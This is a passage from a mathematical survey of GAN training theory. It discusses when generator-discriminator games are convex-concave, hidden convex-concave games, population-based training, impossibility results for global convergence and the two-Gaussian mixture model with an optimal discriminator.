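The matrices $ww^\top$, $xx^\top$ and $(b+z)(b+z)^\top$ have no negative eigenvalues. Since $f'' \le 0$, neither second derivative has a positive eigenvalue, so $V$ is concave in $b$ as well as in $w$.

Nie and Patel call the game concave-concave and present this as essentially different from the usual convex-concave assumption. This holds for the logistic loss but not for every loss their lemma covers. With the Wasserstein loss, $f'' = 0$ and the game becomes an $n$-dimensional version of the previous section's bilinear game, which is both concave-concave and convex-concave. With the logistic loss, the generator's curvature near equilibrium is about $-\|w\|^2/4$ in the direction of $w$. This is $-0.0025$ at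 $\|w\| = 0.1$, and the curvature is not positive for any $w$.

The alternative generator loss $-\mathbb{E}\, f(D(G(z)))$ is convex in $b$ here, but this does not always make the field monotone. In one dimension, expanding $J + J^\top$ for small $w$ shows that the field is not monotone near the equilibrium whenever $|m| > \sigma$, for example when the data have mean 2 and standard deviation 1.

### The scaling example

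A linear discriminator is a weak opponent, and the Wasserstein loss makes the linear GANs convex-concave. Neither excuse applies to the scaling example, where $D(x) = wx^2$ and $G(z) = az$. Its generator curvature is

$$V_{aa} = -2w\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^2 f'(-wa^2z^2)\right] + 4a^2w^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^4 f''(-wa^2z^2)\right].$$

For the logistic loss and small $w$, expanding $f'$ and $f''$ around zero gives

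$$V_{aa} \approx -\frac{w}{3} - \frac{3a^2w^2}{10}.$$

At $a = 1$ this curvature is about $-0.036$ for $w = 0.1$ and $+0.030$ for $w = -0.1$. Moving closer to the equilibrium shrinks both values toward zero without changing their signs. Every neighbourhood of the equilibrium therefore contains discriminators that make the generator's problem locally convex and others that make it locally concave. With the Wasserstein loss the curvature is exactly $-2w/3$ for every $a$, so it also changes sign with $w$. With the alternative generator loss, the leading term is also $-w/3$.

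For positive $w$, $V$ falls faster and faster as the generator widens its samples. For negative $w$, $V$ has its minimum at $a = 0$, where every sample is zero. (For a Wasserstein GAN that also learns a shift, Gemp and Mahadevan find that weaker forms of monotonicity fail as well.)

Nagarajan and Kolter extend the calculation to polynomials of any degree, with normally distributed noise and any one-dimensional data. If only the linear coefficient of the discriminator is nonzero and $f'' < 0$, $V$ is concave in each of the generator's coefficients. For the Wasserstein loss, they use the discriminator $D(x) = w_2x^2$. The curvature in the coefficient of $z^j$ is $-2w_2\,\mathbb{E}[z^{2j}]$, which is negative for every $w_2 > 0$. It is more negative for higher powers of $z$. At $w_2 = 0.01$, the curvature is $-0.02$ for the coefficient of $z$ and $-0.3$ for that of $z^3$.

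### Why the logistic loss rules out convexity everywhere

*GANs Training* (Guo and Mounjid, 2021) analyses a GAN whose discriminator is expressive enough for its generator. The data are Gaussian, the generator is $G(z) = az + b$, and the discriminator can be any quadratic function of $x$. The logarithm of the ratio of two Gaussian densities is quadratic, so for every generator with $a > 0$, one of these functions is the optimal discriminator.

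Guo and Mounjid confirm that $V$ is concave in the discriminator's parameters. For the generator, they set $a = 0$, which places every sample at $b$, and compare two discriminators. The objective is concave in $b$ everywhere with $D(x) = 1 + x + x^2$, but with $D(x) = 1 + x - x^2$ it is convex for $b$ between about $-0.54$ and $1.54$ and concave elsewhere.

The concave tails are unavoidable with the logistic loss. $V$ is a sum of two average log-probabilities, so it never exceeds zero, and a convex function defined for all parameter values cannot be bounded above unless it is constant. So if the generator's parameters can take any value, $V$ can be convex in them for every discriminator only if it does not depend on them, whatever the size of the networks. Keeping the assumption with this loss requires restricting the parameters or asking for convexity only near an equilibrium.

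### Curvature at the equilibrium

Nowozin and colleagues prove a local convergence theorem that requires the generator's curvature to be at least some $\delta > 0$ throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. This condition usually fails in the realisable case, where some generator reproduces the data exactly.

Suppose that at equilibrium the discriminator gives a score of zero to all data and to all samples from nearby generators. Then for every nearby $\theta$

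$$V(\theta, \psi^*) = f(0) + f(0) = 2f(0),$$

where $\psi^*$ stands for the discriminator's equilibrium parameters. The objective does not change with $\theta$, so all its derivatives in $\theta$ are zero, including $V_{\theta\theta}$. No $\delta > 0$ is possible, whatever the loss or the architecture. Once the discriminator has nothing left to detect, it also gives the generator no reason to prefer the correct parameters over neighbouring ones.

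The condition on nearby samples is necessary for this argument. Suppose all the data lie at 0, the generator places all its samples at $b$, and the discriminator is $D(x) = c - x^2$ with $c$ as its only parameter. The objective is

$$V(b, c) = f(c) + f(b^2 - c).$$

At the equilibrium $b = c = 0$, the logistic loss gives $V_{bb} = 1$ and $V_{cc} = -1/2$, so the theorem applies. The discriminator is zero on the data but scores a nearby sample at $-b^2$, because its term $-x^2$ is fixed in advance and gives the generator the location of the data. A discriminator that has to learn this location has no such term.

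Nagarajan and Kolter first guarantee the condition by assuming that all nearby generators produce samples in the same region as the data. They then relax this assumption and instead assume directly that the discriminator gives nearby samples a score of zero. They note that without this, the discriminator could slope at the edge of the data and push samples outwards, so the generator might not be at equilibrium.

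Nowozin and colleagues claim that these conditions are necessary if the word "strong" is dropped. This is true at the equilibrium itself, since a minimum cannot have negative curvature, but not in a neighbourhood of it. The scaling example reproduces the data perfectly at its equilibrium $a = 1$, $w = 0$, yet the generator's curvature is negative for every small positive $w$.

### Why convexity in the distribution does not carry over

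For a fixed discriminator, $V$ is linear in the generated distribution but not in the generator's parameters, because the distribution does not depend linearly on them.

In the scaling example, averaging the parameters $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1.5$ gives $a = 1$, whose samples have a mean square of $1/3$. An equal mixture of the two generators' samples has a larger mean square, about 0.42. With the Wasserstein loss, the mixture has $V \approx -0.083w$, the average of the two generators' values, but the averaged parameter has $V = 0$. For positive $w$, the value at the midpoint is above this average, so $V$ is not convex in $a$.

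A change of coordinates removes the problem here. If the generator's parameter is $s = a^2$ instead of $a$, so that $G(z) = \sqrt{s}\,z$, the Wasserstein objective becomes

$$V = \tfrac{1}{3}\,w\,(1 - s),$$

which is linear in $s$ and in $w$. The samples and the discriminator are the same as before, but the objective is now convex-concave. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021), in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, call games of this kind hidden convex-concave games. Each player controls parameters that pass through a nonlinear function before they enter a convex-concave game, and the nonlinear function distorts the landscape. With the logistic loss this particular change of coordinates is not enough, because $V_{ss} = w^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^4 f''(-wsz^2)]$ is negative for $w \neq 0$.

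For larger GANs, one can work out how restrictive convexity is. Most discriminator networks end in a linear layer, so rescaling that layer multiplies the score by any number $t$, positive or negative. For small $t$,

$$\mathbb{E}\, f(-tD(G_\theta(z))) \approx f(0) - t f'(0)\,\mathbb{E}\, D(G_\theta(z)).$$

If the left side is convex in $\theta$ for all small positive $t$, the average score $\mathbb{E}\, D(G_\theta(z))$ must be concave in $\theta$. If it is convex for all small negative $t$, the average score must be convex. Both hold only if every discriminator's average score changes linearly with $\theta$. If the family of discriminators is rich enough, any two different distributions get different average scores from at least one discriminator, so the generated distribution would also have to change linearly with $\theta$.

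The average score is linear in the parameters of some generators, such as one that chooses between fixed distributions with probabilities given by its parameters, but not in the weights of a network that moves its samples continuously as those weights change. The argument uses only discriminators close to zero, so it also rules out convexity in a small neighbourhood of an equilibrium with a zero discriminator. It applies to the Wasserstein loss as well. Linearity of the average score is necessary for convexity but not sufficient. In Nie and Patel's GAN, the average score $w\cdot b$ is linear in $b$, but the logistic loss makes the objective concave.

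In all these examples, the objective is concave in the discriminator's parameters because the discriminator is linear in them. One hidden layer is enough to break this concavity. If the one-dimensional GAN with a shift and the Wasserstein loss uses the two-layer discriminator $D(x) = w_1w_2x$ instead of $D(x) = wx$, the objective becomes $V = w_1w_2(m - b)$. Its Hessian in $(w_1, w_2)$ has eigenvalues $m - b$ and $-(m - b)$, one of which is positive unless $b = m$, so $V$ is not concave in the discriminator's parameters. Dong notes that when both convexity for the generator and concavity for the discriminator fail, as they do for neural networks, the classical theorems no longer justify exchanging the order of minimisation and maximisation.

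### Convergence without convexity

The convex-concave theorems give sufficient conditions, so a GAN that violates them may still train successfully. The two small GANs in this section show that training can converge without convexity and can fail to converge with it. The table describes simultaneous training near the equilibrium in the limit of small steps.

| GAN | Loss | Convex-concave? | Training |
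|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussian | Logistic | No | Converges |
| Shifted Gaussian | Wasserstein | Yes | Circles the equilibrium |
| Scaling example | Logistic | No | Converges |
| Scaling example | Wasserstein | No | Orbits the equilibrium |

Nie and Patel prove the result for the shifted Gaussian with the logistic loss. The result for the scaling example with the same loss appears in Nagarajan and Kolter's plots. Nagarajan and Kolter also remark that gradient descent converges if the game is convex-concave. This is too strong for plain gradient steps, because the only convex-concave case in the table does not converge.

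The logistic loss does better than the Wasserstein loss because of its curvature. It makes the generator's problem concave, but also makes the discriminator's problem strictly concave. In the shifted Gaussian GAN, the generator's harmful curvature of about $-\|w\|^2/4$ vanishes as $w$ approaches zero. The discriminator's curvature tends to $-(\sigma^2 I + mm^\top)/2$, which does not vanish and damps the rotation. The Wasserstein loss has no curvature for either player.

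Training can also converge from distant starting points when the landscape is non-convex. Flokas and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, training reaches a solution of the hidden game if that game is strictly convex for one player or strictly concave for the other. The theorem also requires that the solution be reachable from the starting point and that each input to the hidden game have its own parameters. It does not cover the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss, because the hidden game there is linear in both $s$ and $w$. Training in that example orbits the solution instead of converging, which shows that the strictness condition is needed.

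Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that alternating training of sufficiently wide two-layer neural networks reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability over a suitable random initialisation. The underlying objective must be strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, with a coupling that is linear in each. Both networks also take fixed data as input, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output, so the theorem does not cover the standard GAN directly.

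## Global guarantees without convexity in the parameters

Even GANs with two parameters can violate the convex-concave assumption, so several groups have looked for global guarantees that don't require it. Some relax the assumption, and others look for convexity somewhere other than in the parameters.

### Weaker conditions than monotonicity

A convex-concave objective gives a monotone field $F$, and monotonicity has weaker relatives. $F$ is pseudomonotone if, for all allowed $\omega$ and $\omega'$,

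$$F(\omega')\cdot(\omega - \omega') \ge 0 \implies F(\omega)\cdot(\omega - \omega') \ge 0.$$

It is quasimonotone if the conclusion holds whenever the product on the left is strictly positive. (Gemp and Mahadevan print a strict inequality in the conclusion of this second definition as well, which would make the two properties equivalent.)

If $\omega'$ is an equilibrium with $F(\omega') = 0$, the premise of pseudomonotonicity holds automatically, so training on a pseudomonotone field never moves away from the equilibrium in the limit of small steps. Quasimonotonicity gives a weaker guarantee, but it is the weakest condition in this family, so a field that violates it also violates the others.

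A field can be quasimonotone only if $v^\top J v \ge 0$ at every point, for every direction $v$ perpendicular to $F$. The scaling example with the Wasserstein loss fails this test. Choosing $v = \left(\tfrac13(1-a^2),\ -\tfrac23 aw\right)$ gives

$$v^\top J v = -\tfrac{2}{27}\,w\,(1-a^2)^2,$$

which is negative for every positive $w$ unless $a = \pm 1$. Half the squared distance to the equilibrium at $a = 1$ changes at the rate $w(a-1)^2/3$, so training moves away from the equilibrium while $w$ is positive and towards it while $w$ is negative.

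Gemp and Mahadevan study a larger Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator and a quadratic discriminator. For one-dimensional data with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they take $G(z) = az + b$ with $a > 0$ and $D(x) = w_2x^2 + w_1x$. If the noise has mean zero and variance one, the objective is

$$V = w_2\left(\sigma^2 + m^2 - a^2 - b^2\right) + w_1(m - b).$$

Gemp and Mahadevan test simultaneous and alternating training, as well as unrolled training, in which the generator's update accounts for several future discriminator steps. They also test the stabilising penalties of Mescheder and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter, and all linear combinations of $F$, $JF$ and $J^\top F$, which include a first-order approximation to extragradient. None of these rules is quasimonotone on the full model, and they conclude that no existing GAN training algorithm is globally convergent there. This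 conclusion is too strong, because a rule can converge without being quasimonotone, as one does in their own experiments.

### Learning the mean before the variance

The full model becomes tractable if training takes it in stages. With $w_2$ held at zero, the objective is $w_1(m - b)$, which is the bilinear game again. Gemp and Mahadevan leave its circles by moving at right angles to the usual direction. They replace $F$ by $-\tfrac12(J - J^\top)F$, a rule they call crossing-the-curl. (Another group proposed it independently as symplectic gradient adjustment.) In the bilinear game the rule gives

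$$\dot w_1 = -w_1, \qquad \dot b = m - b,$$

so both parameters head straight for the equilibrium.

Once $b = m$, the objective is $w_2(\sigma^2 - a^2)$, the scaling example up to constants. Here crossing-the-curl is pseudomonotone, and dividing its step by $4a^2$ makes it strongly monotone:

$$\dot w_2 = -w_2, \qquad \dot a = \frac{\sigma^2 - a^2}{2a}.$$

The second equation is the same as $\tfrac{d}{dt}a^2 = \sigma^2 - a^2$, so the variance of the samples converges exponentially from any $a > 0$. The generator must match the mean first because an error in $b$ changes the target for $a^2$ to $\sigma^2 + m^2 - b^2$. If $b^2$ exceeds $m^2 + \sigma^2$, the target is negative, so no generator can reach it.

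When the data have several dimensions, the generator must also learn covariances, and crossing-the-curl is no longer quasimonotone, even in two dimensions. Gemp and Mahadevan therefore learn the generator's matrix one row at a time, because each row's problem is bilinear when the other rows are fixed.

In their main experiment, they skip the first stage by assuming a known mean, and train all the covariance parameters together. The table gives the average number of steps needed to reduce the distance to the equilibrium to 0.1% of its initial value, and the share of 100 trials that reached this threshold within 100,000 steps.

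| Rule | 1 dimension | 2 dimensions | 4 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 100,000 (0%) | 100,000 (0%) | 100,000 (0%) |
| Extragradient, fixed step size | 83,315 (40%) | 98,244 (5%) | 99,499 (1%) |
| Penalty of Mescheder and colleagues | 6,354 (94%) | 33,583 (68%) | 77,589 (23%) |
| Penalty of Nagarajan and Kolter | 395 (100%) | 2,595 (100%) | 33,505 (70%) |
| Approximate extragradient | 116 (100%) | 1,321 (100%) | 34,929 (67%) |
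| Crossing-the-curl | 110 (100%) | 1,441 (100%) | 34,888 (68%) |

Nagarajan and Kolter's penalty is not quasimonotone on this problem, but it succeeded in every trial in one and two dimensions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to extragradient, because all the other rules used an adaptive step size. In four dimensions, the row-by-row procedure raised the success rate to 88% and needed 20,549 steps on average.

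The guarantee thus depends on a schedule built by hand for this model, in which separate parameters control the mean and the variance. The weights of a neural network don't divide this way. Gemp and Mahadevan see a parallel in the common practice of training GANs on small images first and larger ones later. The parallel is suggestive, but their theorems don't cover that practice.

### Hidden convex-concave games

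The scaling example with the Wasserstein loss is a hidden convex-concave game, with $s = a^2$ as the generator's hidden variable. In general, the objective of such a game has the form

$$V(\theta, \psi) = L(p, q), \qquad p_i = p_i(\theta_i), \quad q_j = q_j(\psi_j),$$

where $L$ is convex in $p$ and concave in $q$, and each output $p_i$ or $q_j$ is a smooth function of its own block of parameters. The goal is a pair of parameter settings whose outputs form an equilibrium $(p^*, q^*)$ of $L$.

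Gradient training moves the outputs at uneven speeds. By the chain rule,

$$\dot p_i = -\|\nabla p_i\|^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i},$$

so an output hardly moves where its gradient is small. The ordinary distance to the solution can then grow during training. Flokas and colleagues correct for this with a distance that gives more weight to regions where the outputs move slowly:

$$H = \sum_i \int_{p_i^*}^{p_i} \frac{x - p_i^*}{\|\nabla p_i\|^2}\,dx + \sum_j \int_{q_j^*}^{q_j} \frac{x - q_j^*}{\|\nabla q_j\|^2}\,dx.$$

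When one differentiates $H$ over training time, the weights cancel the speeds. Convexity and concavity of $L$ then give

$$\dot H \le L(p^*, q) - L(p, q^*) \le 0,$$

where the last step holds because $(p^*, q^*)$ is an equilibrium. Training never moves away from the solution as measured by $H$.

For bilinear $L$ it never gets any closer either. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, prove that $H$ is then exactly constant. In the scaling example with the Wasserstein loss,

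$$H = \tfrac14\left(a^2 - 1 - 2\ln|a|\right) + \tfrac12 w^2.$$

A run that starts at $a = 0.5$, $w = 0$ keeps $H$ at its initial value of about 0.16, so $a$ swings between 0.5 and about 1.61 forever. If each player has two strategies in the hidden game, every orbit is periodic, provided both outputs can reach their equilibrium values from the starting point. With more strategies, the motion can be more complicated, but almost every run keeps returning arbitrarily close to its start. Finite steps make this worse, because $H$ never decreases under simultaneous training with sigmoid outputs. In the two-strategy games, the time averages of the outputs do reach the equilibrium, as $a^2$ averages 1 in the scaling example.

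A little curvature in $L$ changes this. Subtracting a penalty $\tfrac{\delta}{2}w^2$ from the objective of the scaling example gives

$$\dot H = -\delta w^2.$$

$H$ now falls whenever $w \neq 0$, and $w$ cannot stay at zero unless $a^2 = 1$. Since $H$ is infinite at $a = 0$, training can't approach the line where the generator is stuck, so every start with $a \neq 0$ leads to one of the two equilibria. This is the strongest global statement the example allows. The penalty does not move the equilibria, because $w = 0$ at both. Flokas and colleagues analyse nearly the same GAN with Gaussian data and find that, with finite steps and sampled gradients, training still converges with the penalty but keeps cycling without it.

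Their general recipe penalises the squared outputs of both players, which can move the solution. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(s^2 - w^2)$ to the scaling objective shifts the equilibrium to $s = 1/(1 + 9\lambda^2)$. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the generator is about 4% too narrow. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this error but lowers the guaranteed speed of convergence.

Flokas and colleagues' convergence theorem also requires a reachable solution and separate parameters for each output, which are harder to ensure in a real GAN. Each block of parameters can only move back and forth along the path that gradient ascent on its own output would follow, so it cannot reach $p_i^*$ if that path leads to a local maximum of $p_i$ below $p_i^*$. The 2019 paper constructs games that converge to such false equilibria from a set of starting points with positive probability. A GAN over a finite list of possible samples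 can keep the parameters separate, with one for each sample's probability and one for each score. Flokas and colleagues show that such a GAN converges with the logistic loss, without the optimal discriminator that Goodfellow and colleagues' proof needed. In a neural network, however, the scores of all samples depend on the same weights.

### Solving for the samples before the weights

Sahiner, Ergen and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Convexity of Wasserstein GANs*, give up gradient training and rewrite the whole problem. They use finite sets of data points $x$ and noise vectors $z$, and a discriminator with one hidden layer,

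$$D(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\sigma(u_j\cdot x), \qquad \|u_j\| \le 1,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The discriminator pays a penalty $\beta\sum_j|v_j|$, and the generator pays a penalty $\mathcal R$ of its own.

For fixed $u_j$, the objective is linear in $v_j$ apart from the penalty, so one can solve the discriminator's problem by hand. Suppose the sum of $\sigma(u\cdot x)$ over the data differs from the corresponding sum over the generated samples by more than $\beta$ for some $u$. Then the discriminator can raise its objective without limit by increasing the size of $v$. If no such $u$ exists, its best choice is $v = 0$. The generator's problem is therefore to minimise $\mathcal R$ subject to

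$$\max_{\|u\|\le 1}\left|\sum_x \sigma(u\cdot x) - \sum_z \sigma(u\cdot G(z))\right| \le \beta.$$

The activation function determines what the generator has to match. A linear activation compares means, and a quadratic one compares second moments. A ReLU, which replaces negative inputs with zero, compares sums over the data on one side of a plane.

With a quadratic activation and $\mathcal R$ equal to the sum of squares of all generated values, the problem has a closed-form solution. The constraint is convex in the second moments of the generated samples, though not in the sample matrix itself. The solution replaces each singular value $\varsigma$ of the data matrix with $\sqrt{\varsigma^2 - \beta}$, or drops it if $\varsigma^2 < \beta$. In a finite-sample version of the scaling example where data and noise have the same sum of squares $S$, this gives $a = \sqrt{1 - \beta/S}$. The samples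 shrink as far as the tolerance $\beta$ allows, because smaller samples reduce $\mathcal R$. With $\beta = 0.1S$, the generated distribution is about 5% too narrow.

The method then looks for weights that produce the chosen samples. For a generator with one hidden ReLU layer, Sahiner and colleagues prove that this step is also equivalent to a convex problem if the layer has at least $n_zd + 1$ neurons, where $n_z$ is the number of noise vectors and $d$ is the dimension of the data. For 1,000 noise vectors and colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, that is over 12 million neurons. The running time is polynomial in the problem size if the rank of the noise matrix is fixed, but it grows exponentially with that rank.

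With a ReLU discriminator, the general result is weaker. The problem becomes a convex-concave game in which each player's allowed choices depend on the other's, so theorems for players with separate convex sets do not apply directly. In one dimension the problem is still convex. For example, with two data points at $-1$ and $1$, the optimal generated samples are $-0.9$ and $0.9$ when $\beta = 0.1$, but both are 0 when $\beta = 1$. This mode collapse is the global optimum of the regularised problem, so a better optimiser cannot remove it.

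Sahiner and colleagues also generated faces with linear generators and quadratic discriminators, raising the resolution in stages from 4 by 4 to 64 by 64 pixels. The closed-form solution took 153 seconds, while training the corresponding GAN by gradient methods took 11,696 seconds. The gradient version used a different penalty on the discriminator, so the two methods did not solve exactly the same problem. The theorems concern the optimum of the rewritten problem and do not establish whether gradient steps on the original weights would find it.

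### Training populations of networks

Another way to obtain convexity is to let each player choose a probability distribution over parameter settings. The generator player then has a population of generators with distribution $p(\theta)$, and the discriminator player has a population with distribution $q(\psi)$. The average objective is linear in $p$ and in $q$ whatever the networks look like. Adding entropy terms makes it strictly convex-concave:

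$$\iint V(\theta,\psi)\,p(\theta)\,q(\psi)\,d\theta\,d\psi + \tau\int p\log p\,d\theta - \tau\int q\log q\,d\psi.$$

The temperature $\tau > 0$ sets how strongly the players prefer spread-out distributions. At equilibrium, $p(\theta)$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac1\tau\int V(\theta,\psi)\,q(\psi)\,d\psi\right),$$

and $q$ has the same form with the sign reversed.

Gradient training of this game moves many copies of each network at once. Each copy follows its gradient averaged over the opposing population, plus random noise whose size depends on $\tau$. The objective is convex in the distributions, but the copies move through parameter space, where $V$ need not be convex, so convergence needs further conditions.

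An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, prove exponential convergence from any starting distribution, in the limit of small steps and infinitely many copies. They allow $V$ to violate convexity and concavity locally, with a curvature of up to $m$ in the wrong direction, as long as it behaves like a strongly convex-concave function for parameters more than a distance $R$ apart. The temperature must be high enough for the noise to smooth out the local violations:

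$$R \le \sqrt{2\pi\tau/m}.$$

For $m = R = 1$, this requires $\tau$ to be at least about 0.16. Near a minimum with curvature 1, that temperature spreads the parameters with a standard deviation of about 0.4. The population therefore converges to a distribution that contains many imperfect networks.

The theorem also limits how strongly the players interact by bounding how fast each player's gradient may change with the opponent's parameters. The learning-rate ratio enters the two bounds in opposite ways and cancels from their product. Since a GAN's players share one objective, both bounds apply to the same mixed second derivatives, so adjusting the ratio cannot get around them. Even with no local violations and curvature $\kappa$ for both players, the interaction may be at most $\kappa/2$. The convex-concave theorems have no such limit, so the condition probably comes from the method of proof.

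A GAN with the logistic loss does not satisfy these assumptions unless it has an extra penalty or bounded parameters. Its objective never exceeds zero, but a function that is strongly convex at long range grows without limit. The equilibrium formula also fails because, with $V \le 0$, the exponential is at least 1 everywhere, so its integral over an unbounded parameter space is infinite and $p$ cannot be a probability distribution.

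An and Lu also study how convergence depends on the ratio $\eta$ of the discriminator's learning rate to the generator's. Their guaranteed rate for both players is proportional to $\min\{1, \eta\}$. Raising $\eta$ above 1 doesn't change this factor, but a large $\eta$ forces training to take smaller steps. In the game $V = \tfrac12\theta^2 + \theta\psi - \tfrac12\psi^2$, for example, the best step size at $\eta = 1$ multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by about 0.71 per step. At $\eta = 100$, the best factor in the long run is about 0.96. An and Lu therefore recommend learning rates of similar size, at least for quadratic games and for populations that meet their assumptions.

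Global convergence can fail at low temperature. An and Wang (2026), in *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, cite a construction in which the populations oscillate, and their theorem is local. Earlier local results required equilibrium distributions with thin tails, which give exponential convergence. An and Wang allow tails that fall off only as a power of the distance, as happens when the objective grows logarithmically. They prove that populations still converge if they start close enough to equilibrium and without too much weight far out, and that the squared error shrinks at least as fast as a power of the training time. They also show that no exponential rate can hold for all allowed starts, by constructing starts with a little extra mass far out in the tails, where the restoring force is weak.

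### A GAN with an exact description in high dimensions

Bond and Doğan (2026), in *Effective Covariance Dynamics in Solvable High-Dimensional GANs*, take a single, simple model and describe the whole course of training. The data are $n$-dimensional vectors

$$x = Uc + \text{noise},$$

where $c$ has a small fixed number $d$ of coordinates and the columns of the matrix $U$ span the directions to learn. The generator has the same form with its own matrix in place of $U$, and the discriminator scores a sample by its squared length after projection onto $d$ learned directions. Each training step uses one real and one generated sample, so the individual weights move randomly.

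Learning depends on how well the three sets of directions line up. Bond and Doğan prove that, as $n$ grows, these overlaps follow a deterministic system of differential equations. Over any fixed training time, measured in units of $n$ steps, the expected error of this approximation is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Because the discriminator is quadratic, it responds only to second moments. Classes with different means, strengths and correlations therefore affect training only through one matrix, the average of $cc^\top$ over all the data.

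The eigenvalues of this matrix determine whether training succeeds when the generator uses the same matrix and the same noise level. The generator starts to learn when the largest eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the learning rates and the noise. It recovers all the directions only if every relevant eigenvalue lies between this threshold and an upper limit, above which the correct solution becomes unstable. Correlation can help learning begin. Two features of variance 1 have eigenvalues of 1 and 1 if they are uncorrelated, and 1.5 and 0.5 if their correlation is 0.5. If the threshold were 1.2, the generator would start to learn only in the correlated case, and it would not recover both directions because the second eigenvalue is too small.

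Bond and Doğan can thus predict how training proceeds from a given start with noisy gradients, which the other approaches cannot do. However, their equations hold only over a fixed training time, and they base their conclusions about success on the stability of particular solutions. This is weaker than a proof that every start leads to the right solution.

### Games in which no reasonable algorithm converges

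All these guarantees restrict the game, and *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (Letcher, 2020) proves that some restriction is necessary. Its main theorem covers every algorithm, deterministic or random, that computes its next parameters from the previous ones. The paper calls such an algorithm reasonable if it can come to rest only at stationary points and it avoids strict maxima, where both players would do better by moving in any direction. Avoiding strict maxima means that, for any bounded set of starting points, suitable settings such as a small step size ensure that almost none of them lead to a strict maximum.

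Letcher then constructs a smooth game with two parameters whose only stationary point is a strict maximum. Both players' losses tend to infinity as the parameters do. A reasonable algorithm therefore has no point to converge to, so it must either diverge to infinite losses or keep moving within a bounded region. This cannot happen with a single smooth loss that tends to infinity with its parameters, because such a loss always has a minimum.

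The game in this theorem is not zero-sum. The players' interaction is, but each also has a loss term of its own. A strictly zero-sum game could not satisfy the growth condition, since one player's loss falls whenever the other's rises. For zero-sum games Letcher proves a narrower theorem with the objective

$$V(x,y) = xy - \tfrac12x^2 + \tfrac12y^2 + \tfrac14x^4 - \tfrac14y^4,$$

which $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. The behaviour of simultaneous training with small steps is easy to work out. Half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate

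$$x^2 + y^2 - x^4 - y^4,$$

which is positive inside the circle of radius 1, except at the origin, and negative outside the circle of radius $\sqrt2$. Training ends up between the two circles, where there is no stationary point, and it circulates there forever.

Letcher proves that the same failure occurs for several specific methods when their step sizes are small enough. These include alternating training, extragradient and its optimistic variant, Mescheder and colleagues' stabilised method, symplectic gradient adjustment, and several methods in which each player anticipates the other's next move. They do not include Adam, though the first theorem applies to it if Adam is reasonable.

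Letcher's remaining theorem shows that training can fail even when a game has a good stationary point. For any reasonable algorithm, any bounded continuous distribution of starting points and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a game whose only stationary point is a strict minimum, yet training fails to converge to it with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The construction changes the first game only in a tiny region around its strict maximum, replacing the maximum with a minimum.

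These theorems show that no reasonable algorithm works for every game in a broad class. Guarantees can still hold for smaller classes, such as the hidden convex-concave games, and Letcher leaves open whether GANs behave like the constructed games.

In the realisable case, a perfect generator paired with a discriminator that scores every sample zero is a stationary point. The objective is flat in the generator's parameters there, so this point is not a strict maximum. A realisable GAN therefore cannot have a strict maximum as its only stationary point, the situation that caused the failure in the first theorem and in the zero-sum game. However, the set of starting points that lead to the good stationary point could still be very small.

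## The optimal-discriminator assumption and the mixture of two Gaussians

In ordinary training, the discriminator lags behind the generator, which keeps changing. Many arguments about GANs remove this lag by assuming that the discriminator reaches its optimal parameters before every generator step. Goodfellow and colleagues make this assumption in their Proposition 2, for a generator whose distribution is updated directly. Li, Madry and colleagues (2018) make it for a generator updated through its parameters in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, and prove global convergence for a small GAN with a nonconvex objective.

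### One function instead of a game

If the discriminator is always optimal, the generator minimises

$$M(\theta) = \max_{\psi} V(\theta, \psi).$$

A generator step against an optimal discriminator is a descent step on $M$, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof. The change in the best $\psi$ does not affect the gradient of $M$, because the gradient of $V$ in $\psi$ is zero at a smooth maximum. Descent on a single function cannot cycle when the steps are small, but it can end in a poor local minimum because $M$ need not be convex.

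In the scaling example with the logistic loss, this is enough for global convergence. For $a \neq 0$, $V$ is strictly concave in $w$ and falls without limit in both directions, so there is exactly one best $w$. The slope of $V$ at $w = 0$ is $(1-a^2)/6$, so the best $w$ has the same sign as $1 - a^2$. The generator therefore widens its samples when $0 < a < 1$ and narrows them when $a > 1$. In the limit of small steps, $a$ converges to $1$ or $-1$ from every nonzero start without overshooting. Near $a = 1$ the best discriminator is $w \approx 5(1-a^2)/3$, and the generator's error shrinks like $e^{-10t/9}$. The generator converges even though $M$ has two separate minima and so cannot be convex.

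The loss and the available discriminators determine what $M$ measures. With the logistic loss and no restriction on the discriminator, $M$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, up to constants. With the Wasserstein loss and a cap on the discriminator's steepness, it is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. *Generative Adversarial Learning from Deterministic Processes* (2026) sets out the conditions for the logistic case. If the data and the generated samples both have strictly positive densities, there is an optimal discriminator, unique up to sets of probability zero. Training then minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence if the discriminator's family contains the optimum for every generator. With a smaller family, $M$ reflects only the differences that the discriminators in it can detect.

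### The model

Li and colleagues wanted a GAN simple enough to analyse but rich enough to suffer from mode collapse. A single Gaussian has only one mode, so they use two. The data come from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1 and means $\mu_1^*$ and $\mu_2^*$. The generator produces a mixture of the same kind, and its parameters are the two means $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$. The discriminator gives a score of 1 to every point in a set $A$ and 0 to every other point, where $A$ is a union of two intervals $[\ell_1, r_1]$ and $[\ell_2, r_2]$. Its parameters are the four endpoints. Up to a constant, the objective is

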